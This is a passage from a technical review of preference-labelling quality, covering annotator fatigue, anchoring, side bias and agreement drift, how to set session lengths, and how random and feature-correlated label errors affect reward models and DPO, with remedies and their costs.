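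Thomas and colleagues interpret this as fatigue. A tired annotator may find it easier to assume that a page is good enough than to check it, which would explain why annotators worked faster and gave higher, more similar scores. Practice could explain the speed, but it wouldn't obviously raise scores.

However, scores fell during sessions in the middle of the night, when annotators were presumably most tired. If fatigue made people more generous, those scores should have risen too. Some of the daytime rise may also be due to the time of day, since scores climb between early morning and early afternoon anyway. I would treat the 1.09 points as evidence that labels change within a session, but I am less confident about the cause.

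Like other shifts in an annotator's standard, this one should mostly cancel out when annotators compare responses, but it could still affect how strongly they say they prefer one.

#### The first label of a session

Annotators' first scores predicted their later ones. After a first score of "bad", later pages were 9% more likely to be scored "bad" and 14% less likely to be scored "perfect". After a first score of "perfect", later pages were 47% more likely to be scored "perfect". Thomas and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to judge things relative to an early value.

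Generous annotators would produce some of this pattern without any anchoring. The way the effect faded is better evidence of anchoring. The second score was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely to, and the influence disappeared some time after the tenth. An annotator's general generosity wouldn't fade that quickly. Practice items at the start of every session, not only the first, should remove most of this effect.

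#### Side bias and task switching

The Bing study also included direct comparisons, in which annotators chose between two pages of search results. In one test, the pages were identical except that one had a bright green background that made the text hard to read. Among 1,000 untrained annotators, 32% preferred the green page when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. These percentages give a β of about 0.29 in the formula for side bias.

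Experienced annotators showed much less bias. Across 50,000 comparisons of about 5,000 pairs, pages shown on the left had a share of preferences about 2% higher, roughly 50.5% instead of 49.5%. The two tests used different pages as well as different people, so experience may not explain all of the difference in bias.

In a separate set of more than 300 million small tasks, annotators worked on an average of 2.14 types of task a day, and more than half switched types within any 12-minute window. Each additional type was associated with a drop of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy on items with known answers. This doesn't show that switching causes mistakes, because people may switch after doing badly at a task or being blocked from it.

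All these effects were smaller than the differences between individual annotators. Even after allowing for time of day, the middle half of annotators spanned about 15 points in how generously they scored. Balancing annotators across models therefore matters more than balancing hours of the day.

### Falling agreement over ten weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed a smaller project for longer. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that people guessing would choose each label equally often.

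Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which suggests good agreement but doesn't show the decline. Any project lasting more than a few weeks should therefore report agreement by period.

The students also gave the same label more times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increases for two of the three. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign of "autopilot". But run length also depends on how often an annotator uses each label. For labels in random order, the average run is about

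1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label. With the final mix of labels in this dataset, that comes to about 1.6. An attentive annotator who correctly labelled 60% of a batch neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85. To separate the two explanations, a developer can shuffle each annotator's labels many times and see whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

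Speed did not predict agreement. The students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. Their time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. They sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement stayed high, so the early gain in speed looks like learning. Setting a minimum time per label to catch tired annotators would have missed the later decline in agreement.

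The researchers also found that agreement had little relation to a tweet's length or to how confidently software had identified its language. They conclude that harder tweets weren't responsible. But these are crude measures of difficulty, since even a four-word tweet can be hard to label if it's sarcastic.

#### Does labelling at the same time help?

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

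| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend having everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or holding shared online sessions.

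I doubt that similar energy or standards explain the figure of 0.98. It corresponds to raw agreement of about 98%, on a task where the line between negative and neutral was often unclear. If they were responsible, agreement should fall gradually as the time gap grows. Instead, it drops sharply after one minute and is then the same for gaps of a few minutes and several hours.

The students may have been working together. At 15 seconds per tweet, a batch takes about two hours, so people who start at the same time will stay within a minute of each other only if their speeds match to within 1% or they keep waiting for one another. People working separately would soon be several minutes apart, but the gap is that large for only 120 tweets. Abdulmumin and colleagues report that the students worked independently and had no access to each other's labels. Whether the students discussed the tweets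 can't be determined from the timestamps, but if they did, the high kappa is weak evidence of how well people working separately would agree.

The academic calendar is another possible explanation, especially for the lower figure of 0.65. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. The fifth batch coincided with the end of a university quarter, when students have more assignments and tests, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. The long gaps therefore came when the students were busier and had already labelled thousands of tweets. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the growing gaps to the calendar, but coursework could also have lowered the quality of the labels directly.

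The released timestamps could be used to compare short and long gaps within the same batch, which would help separate these explanations. A stronger test would randomly assign some items to be labelled in the same hour and others a week apart, with the annotators in separate rooms. Until then, a deadline for each batch is sensible because it stops work from piling up before exams. Shared sessions are riskier because they could raise agreement just by making the labels less independent.

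### People who keep going for months

Much larger projects have found no such decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied nearly nine million image annotations by Mechanical Turk workers. The workers wrote descriptions, wrote questions with answers, or checked other people's answers. The analysis covered workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took roughly five to seven hours.

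| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers checking answers also became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Accuracy stayed stable as speed rose, as we would expect if workers were learning.

Workers' phrasing did become slightly more repetitive, however, and about 7% of those describing images relied heavily on generic sentences that would fit almost any picture. These sentences passed the accuracy check because they were true. In preference labelling, written justifications that become interchangeable could be a similar warning sign.

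The study doesn't rule out fatigue among annotators. It followed people over their whole time on a task, so a worker who was careless for the last half hour of every day could still appear stable. It also covered only people who chose to stay. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied the accuracy needed for payment. A stricter requirement didn't make people more accurate, but it made more of them leave. When workers could see their rating and had to keep it above 96%, 200 of 267 stopped after falling below that level.

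Good workers can be identified early, which may be the more useful finding for a developer. A worker's average accuracy on the first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of their time on the project with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the overall average for everyone. Choosing annotators carefully at the start may therefore improve label quality more than small adjustments to their hours. These tasks mostly had right answers, though, and each check took a few seconds, whereas comparing two long responses takes more sustained attention.

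### Fatigue in preference comparisons

Direct measurements of fatigue in preference labelling are scarce and weak. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025), fifteen professional annotators judged pairs of responses. Five made two-way choices, five used a five-point scale, and five used sliders to record support for and opposition to each response, with anything left unassigned counted as hesitation. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour with two-way choices, 0.06 with the five-point scale, and 0.03 with the sliders.

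I wouldn't use these figures to set a session length. Du doesn't define the quality that declined, and gives no margins of error or session lengths for the fatigue results. With five people per group, one annotator who tired easily could account for much of the difference. The most obvious reading of 0.08, a loss of eight points of agreement per hour, is also hard to believe, because the two-way group would fall from its reported 0.67 to 0.35 in four hours.

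*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found less sign of fatigue among seven people who compared more than 50 pairs of stories. Their pace stayed stable, and four reported no fatigue. Of the three who reported fatigue, one thought it would have changed their labels and two said it might have. The sample is small, and people may not notice their own judgment getting worse.

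Any test for fatigue or drift also has to allow for ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot responses after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were less consistent than those marked "much better". So if a developer repeats comparisons after a month and a third of the labels have changed, that alone isn't evidence of drift. The changes would also need to lean in one direction, such as towards longer responses, or become more common as the interval grows.

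### Breaks and variety

Breaks have clearer effects on whether people keep working than on how well they label. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour's worth of tasks. Some workers got occasional breaks to read a comic, some got breaks to play a small gambling game, and some got no breaks. Each combination of break condition and task had 30 workers, for a total of 270.

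Game breaks and comic breaks both led people to do more work when they were rating Wikipedia articles. The published coefficients imply about three times as many ratings with the game and four and a half times as many with the comic. When people had to decide whether two database entries referred to the same thing, only the comic had this effect. For quick judgments about images, the game made people leave sooner. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that breaks are more useful when the main task is demanding and distracting when it is quick.

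Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the tasks, but a study with 30 people per group could easily miss a small improvement from breaks. Breaks might also make the average label worse if they persuade tired annotators to stay for another two hours.

*Comparing Relaxation Versus Mastery Microbreak Activity* randomly gave 127 people a 40-second break in the middle of a monotonous task and gave 72 others no break. Those who had a break performed better, though the task wasn't labelling. According to The New Daily's *micro breaks still a mystery* (2022), a review of 22 studies found that breaks of up to ten minutes were associated with more energy and less fatigue, but that people may need longer to recover from mentally demanding work. Comparing long responses is probably mentally demanding, so a 40-second break may not be enough.

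Annotators who read violent or abusive material may need breaks for their own well-being, regardless of how the breaks affect the labels. In *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), an experiment on reducing stress among content moderators, participants had a 30-second break after every 20 items. The researchers took that interval from general studies of work breaks and recommend testing other intervals.

The effect of varying the tasks is harder to judge. Switching to another kind of task might relieve boredom, but it also means recalling a different set of instructions, and researchers can't use the Bing data to separate those effects from differences between people. A developer could test the effect of switching by giving some annotators two hours of comparisons and others the same comparisons with 20 minutes of fact-checking in the middle. A third group could rest for those 20 minutes, which would show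 whether any benefit came from the change of task or just from pausing the comparisons.

### Setting a session length

Because the published evidence doesn't point to one safe limit, a developer should set the limit from the project's own data:

1. Record the time of every label, and count a new session after any gap of more than an hour. Thomas and colleagues found that cut-offs between 30 minutes and several hours made little difference to their results.
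2. For a few weeks, randomly assign maximum session lengths, such as 60, 90 and 150 minutes. If people choose for themselves, those who tire easily will stop early, and the long sessions will contain only the people who cope best. Vary the starting hour too, so that the third hour isn't always late afternoon.
3. Give each annotator a separate random order, and spread comparisons with known answers evenly through every session. Some hidden repeats will help to measure self-agreement.
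4. Estimate how the chance of a correct answer depends on the annotator, the comparison, the time since the last break, the annotator's total experience, and the date. Time since the break captures fatigue, experience captures learning, and date captures any drift that annotators share. Experience and date can be separated only if annotators join at different times.
5. Choose the length that gives the most useful information per paid hour.

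The last step requires weighing speed against accuracy. If errors are random and each label is correct with probability p, a label provides roughly (2p − 1)² as much information as a perfect one for measuring a small difference between two models. That fraction is 0.25 at 75% accuracy and 0.16 at 70%, so this five-point drop loses more than a third of the information.

The following example uses invented figures and assumes a paid break of 15 minutes after each session.

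| Time since last break | Labels in this half hour | Accuracy | Worth in perfect labels | Average per paid hour if the session ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 minutes | 15 | 74% | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 30–60 minutes | 17 | 76% | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 60–90 minutes | 18 | 75% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 90–120 minutes | 19 | 72% | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 120–150 minutes | 20 | 69% | 2.9 | 7.0 |

Annotators produce the most labels in the last half hour of a session, but those labels are the least informative. The calculation gives almost equal results for sessions of 90 and 120 minutes, but it treats all errors as random. Tired annotators may increasingly favour the longer response, so I would choose 90 minutes.

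A developer would need about 1,250 comparisons with known answers in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%. Fifty annotators could supply these by completing 25 each per period, but one annotator's results will rarely be enough to set a personal limit. These comparisons should include close cases as well as obvious ones, since a tired annotator can still reject a nonsensical response.

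A small project may never collect that much, so I would start with sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and breaks of at least ten minutes, and shorten the sessions for long documents or disturbing material. This is a judgment based on related tasks, not a tested threshold. I would also pay annotators for their breaks, because people paid only per comparison have a reason to skip them.

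## What flawed labels do to the reward model

Wrong labels from misclicks mostly narrow the gaps between a reward model's scores, but a habit that annotators share, such as picking the longer response, can make the model score a worse response above a better one.

### Random flips

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability P, and a random slip reverses each label with probability ε. The dataset records a win for A if the annotator preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did:

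observed rate = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

If P is 0.75 and ε is 0.1, the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.70. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin between A and B is ln(P / (1 − P)), so it falls from 1.10 to 0.85. A still scores higher than B, so the model's accuracy (how often it scores the preferred response higher) hardly changes.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows why this holds for any pair:

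observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 0.5)

If each label is flipped with probability ε, every majority shrinks towards 50%, but it reverses only when ε is above 0.5. With a limited number of labels, though, a narrower majority is easier to get wrong by chance. For close pairs, the number of labels needed for the same precision grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2ε)².

| Labels flipped | Observed rate if P = 0.75 | Margin | Labels needed |
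|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 25× |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

Flipped labels shrink large margins the most. If 99% of annotators prefer A, flipping 10% of the labels cuts the margin from 4.60 to 2.11. A model's average margin can therefore fall sharply while its rankings stay the same.

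Flawed labels do the most harm when they are so noisy that the reward model ranks close pairs of responses in the wrong order. A smaller margin between scores does little harm by itself. Halving every score doesn't change which response scores highest, so best-of-N selection picks the same response. In reinforcement learning, halved scores change the language model less, but a developer can compensate by adjusting the training settings.

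### Errors that follow a feature

Suppose annotators favour longer responses, and every extra hundred words adds 0.3 to a response's margin over the other. Response A is better than response B by 0.5 but is 200 words shorter. The labels will imply a margin for A of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the reward model will learn that B is better. Collecting more labels with the same bias would make the estimate of −0.1 more precise but would not correct it.

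A reward model can learn this error because it can detect length from the text. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference labels. The trained model can learn a bias towards a visible feature if annotators share that bias, but it can't learn how individual annotators depart from it because it never receives their identities.

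In one experiment, responses were signed with names associated with women or men and with black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators had an average bias of about 1.0 towards one group on each attribute, enough for the favoured name to win 73% of otherwise equal comparisons. The language models initially used each group of names about half the time. After DPO, they used the favoured group 96% to 99% of the time.

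Training amplified the bias because it rewards the favoured feature in every response that has it. If a feature adds c to the score, and k is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, ideal training multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(c/k). With c at 1 and k at 0.5, a feature that appeared in half of responses before training would appear in 88% afterwards.

Ferrara and colleagues also used real labels from 227 annotators. When one response was at least one and a half times as long as the other, they preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened a small language model's answers by 96 tokens (words or parts of words), or a third, and a larger model's by 68. Some of that extra length may have been useful. Responses with formatting such as headings and lists had the same advantage in the labels, but training barely changed how often the models used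 formatting. The size of a skew in the labels is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the trained model.

Reward models can also rely on a feature far more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. Responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time, and responses with a list beat those without one 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to change one feature at a time and compared the choices of four reward models with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs but only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked lists too. Across five features, the average correlation between a feature's presence and preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The researchers didn't retrain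 the models on data without the skew, so the results don't prove that the labels caused the difference.

### What each collection fault does

The table lists the main faults in label collection and their likely effects. "Derived" means the effect follows from the formulas if the fault is present.

| Fault | Likely effect on the reward model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misclicks and lapses of attention | Smaller margins, with mistakes on close pairs | Derived, and measured with artificial flips |
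| Side bias, with random placement | Much the same as random flips | Derived |
| Side bias, with one model always on the left | Higher scores for that model's style | Derived |
| Tired annotators favour the response that is easier to judge | Higher scores for whatever makes it easier | Derived; researchers have measured models learning length bias, but not fatigue as its cause |
| One annotator labels a whole topic | That person's standard, on that topic | Derived |
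| Carry-over, with one order for everyone | Mostly noise, which extra labels on the same pairs don't remove | Derived |
| A screen design that shifts every annotator's standard | The shifted standard | Measured in Kern and colleagues' tweet classifiers, not in reward models |

When responses are placed at random, a side bias of 0.3 has about the same effect on a close comparison as flipping 1% of the labels, and a bias of 1 has about the same effect as flipping 10%. The reward model doesn't learn to favour a side, because its input doesn't include which side a response appeared on.

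Fatigue is more harmful if it changes what annotators choose. Suppose annotators add 0.1 to the margin per hundred extra words when they are fresh and 0.3 when they are tired. If a third of the labels come from tired annotators, the reward model will learn a length bonus of about 0.17. Its input doesn't include when each label was made, so it will apply that bonus to every response. Fatigue could instead push annotators toward shorter answers, which are often easier to judge.

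An annotator's personal biases normally can't enter the reward model, but they can when that annotator labels a whole topic, because the topic then identifies the annotator. Statistical correction won't help here. Ferrara and colleagues show that the difference between two annotators' biases can be determined from their labels only if the two have judged some of the same comparisons, or if other annotators link them through a chain of shared comparisons. Having a second person label part of each topic would provide that link.

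When all annotators see the pairs in the same order, carry-over does less harm to reward model training than to measurements of individual responses. Annotators may all make the same mistake on a pair, but if the shared order is random, these mistakes are unrelated to features such as length or politeness. The model therefore can't learn a pattern from them, and their effect shrinks as more pairs are added.

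### Wu's experiments

Wu studied both annotators and reward models. In the experiment where Wu swapped people's choices before asking for their reasons, each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs, and 39 missed all four of their swaps. Overall, participants missed 91% of the swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%).

This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the software made each swap after the person had chosen, and the next page showed only one response, so they couldn't compare the two again. Many people who didn't report a swap also hadn't accepted it. In 34.5% of the swaps, their written reasons matched the response they had chosen. In 21%, they matched the one swapped in, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. Language models did most of this classification, with some manual checks.

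The experiment suggests that asking annotators to explain a choice will catch few recording errors. A result more directly related to label quality is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time on the ordinary comparisons.

Language models had a different weakness. When Wu told 15 of them that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. When Wu instead told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other response, nine accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time. But some needed their earlier reasoning in the conversation to reject the claim. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

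#### Training on flipped labels

For the reward-model experiment, Wu made five versions of a set of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the labels flipped at random. Wu trained two kinds of model on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons. The table gives results for the smaller model.

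| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Training with 10% of labels flipped changed 11.3% of the reward model's choices. About 6% of all choices went from right to wrong and about 5% went from wrong to right, so the changes mostly cancel out in overall accuracy. Two models trained on the original labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels may not explain the full 11.3%.

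The average reward margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong before any were flipped, which would make the total error rate 23% to 26% when the smaller model's margin halved. The formula predicts that the margin should halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and sooner if many margins are large. The larger model's margin took more flips than that to halve, perhaps because a single pass through the data didn't fit the labels exactly.

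The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. For the smaller model, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random flips don't favour long responses, so the increase didn't come from a length preference in the flipped labels. Length is probably easy for the model to detect, so it had more influence on the scores as better signals weakened. Even random label error may therefore lead to a systematic bias in the model.

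#### Close pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the models' ability to rank responses, while flipping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising because a label that contradicts a large margin produces a bigger training loss. Wu argues that close pairs provide a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns.

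The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that uncertain annotators do. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which trains the model to rank close pairs backwards. An annotator who can't tell two responses apart will choose the better one about half the time, so those labels contain no useful information but don't systematically train the model to prefer the worse response.

#### Choosing the best of several responses

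To measure the effect on a system's answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from sets of up to 64, and the model trained on the original labels then scored that response. When that model also made the selection, the score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%.

Every flawed reward model still gave its chosen response a higher score as the set grew. This is unavoidable, because the maximum of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the maximum of four, even if the numbers are meaningless. A developer who tracks only the reward model's scores could mistake this increase for steady progress.

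These results come from one preprint and one dataset, and real annotators don't flip labels at random. The reference model was trained on the same data as the others, so it shares any bias in the original labels. A flawed model could lose points for differing from the reference even where the reference was wrong. Wu also tested selection, not full reinforcement learning, and both reward models were small by current standards.

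### Why some studies find reward models robust

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance doesn't change until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies, but the preferred response usually kept the higher score.

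"Robust" is too strong a word for some of these results. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. At the low end, a model that was originally right 70% of the time would be right only about 55% of the time, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the quality of the language model's answers instead. They trained models with DPO on summaries and dialogues, using a larger reward model to supply the correct labels, then measured how often the trained model's answer beat the original model's. Below a 30% error rate, raising the label error rate by ten points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than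 half the time at a 45% error rate.

This pattern fits the formula. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of labels needed, while raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples that number. A large dataset can therefore compensate for the first increase much more easily.

Newer studies of random error mostly agree. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and tested the reward models on the standard benchmark RewardBench. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and to 75.7% with half replaced. Random labels are right half the time, so the flip rates were only 12.5% and 25%. In *PaTaRM* (2025), an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fell to chance at 50% flips, where labels carry no information. The paper's own type of reward model reached a higher peak with 10% to 20% flips than with none, which the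 paper attributes to noise discouraging shortcuts.

Some apparent errors don't reduce the margin at all. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 choices from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% went against the response with the higher true score. The trend its theory predicted still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. When annotators choose A 75% of the time, the 25% of choices that go to B are part of the pattern the reward model is supposed to learn. Counting those choices as mistakes makes the model look more tolerant of error than it is.

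Errors in the test labels can also hide damage to the reward model. If a quarter of test labels are wrong at random, a ten-point fall in true accuracy appears as a five-point fall. Systematic errors are worse, because a reward model that has learned the annotators' preference for longer responses will score better on their test labels than a model without that bias.

Studies are less reassuring when label errors depend on features of the responses. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label was flipped depended on such features, and DPO's accuracy fell sharply as flips increased. The most robust method estimated the chance that each label was wrong.

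### When disagreement washes out

Search-engine researchers have long found that annotators can disagree about individual documents without changing which search systems score best. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, checked this on a popular 2019 test. Eight researchers rejudged documents for 43 queries, with two people per query.

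Agreement with the original annotators was poor, partly because the queries didn't describe what the user wanted. Cohen's kappa was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four-level relevance scale, and around 0.3 when the researchers reduced the scale to relevant or irrelevant. But the old and new judgments ranked the search systems in nearly the same order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was between 0.88 and 0.90, so about 94% of pairs of systems kept the same order.

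Averaging explains much of this stability. Each system's score is an average over 43 queries, which shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 6.6, the square root of 43. A strict annotator also lowers all the systems' scores together, so their order doesn't change.

Flawed preference labels can do more harm in training than in ranking a few finished language models. In training, a reward model has to score individual responses, and developers then search for responses with high scores. This search favors responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose scoring errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, half of the top-scoring response's lead over the average response will then be error. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the language model to produce more of the kinds of responses that the reward model overrates.

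Averaging also fails when errors favour the features of particular systems. Some search systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved substantially in Parry and colleagues' rankings. The researchers scored the new annotators' judgments as if a search system had produced them. The average of these judgments scored about 0.81 out of 1 against the original labels, and the best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues warn that a system scoring much higher may have fitted one group's opinions instead of becoming more useful.

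### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on random error | Effect on error that follows a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sides and separate orders | Very low | Turns some systematic error into random error | Prevents errors tied to placement or order |
| A term for side in the training formula | Very low, if the project recorded placement | Recovers some precision | Corrects for uneven placement |
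| A noise-aware loss | Usually low | Restores margins | Can make results worse |
| Terms for features or annotators | Low, but someone must name the feature | Little | Reduces the named bias |
| Extra training pairs that penalise a feature | Writing the pairs and retraining | Little | Reduces the targeted bias, but can overcorrect |
| More labels per comparison | One full judgment each | Reduces it | None if annotators share the error |

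Developers should start by improving how they collect labels, because randomising sides and presentation order costs almost nothing and doesn't require them to guess which responses are better. Breaks and a second annotator for each topic cost more but prevent errors that are hard to remove later.

The safest statistical correction is a side term, which accounts for whether an answer appeared on the left or right. Position has no connection to quality, so the model can attribute any average advantage of the left side to bias. Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better, and labels alone can't show how much of its advantage comes from quality. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same choices fit equally well whether length adds quality or every annotator overvalues it. They suggest settling the question with a small set of labels from annotators known to be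 unbiased, although such people could be difficult to find.

The correction method adds a term for each chosen feature during training. It removed 81% to 95% of the bias towards names and about half of the extra length. A single shared term worked about as well as separate terms for each annotator, so a project can use it even if it didn't record who labelled what. A method designed to handle disagreement between groups removed only 4% to 18% of the bias towards names, because groups that share a bias don't disagree about it.

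Correcting a reward model's bias toward one feature can increase its bias toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that reducing length bias may increase reliance on traits such as flattery or expressed confidence. Ferrara and colleagues found that an existing length penalty, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting from 58% to 70%.

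Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated version of an unwanted feature. Average disagreement between reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores changed little. Disagreement rose by about four to five percentage points for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far.

Noise-aware losses try to undo random flips mathematically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version:

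corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the original labels, but it can't restore the lost information. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies chance variation more as the flip rate ε approaches 0.5. The developer has to know ε, and agreement between annotators gives only a rough estimate of it, because some disagreement is a matter of taste.

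Using a noise-aware loss is riskier when the label errors aren't random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels to create a bias towards shorter responses. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, a noise-aware method called Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins are easily disturbed, did better but took about twice as long per training step.

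Removing or reversing suspicious labels has a similar weakness. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's labels and reversed the 25% that contradicted its scores. Models trained on the altered labels performed better overall. But if most annotators favour long answers, a reward model trained on their labels will score long answers higher, contradicting the careful minority who chose a better short one. Gao and colleagues improved results by discarding close pairs, but this removed more than half of their data and didn't help with purely random flips. It also relied on a reference model that real projects don't have.

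Collecting more labels per comparison is the most expensive remedy, because each annotator has to read both responses. If each label is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time. By the (2p − 1)² measure used for session lengths, that vote is worth 0.47 of a perfect label, while three single labels on different comparisons are worth 0.75 in total. For training, it is therefore usually better to label new comparisons than to add labels to existing ones.
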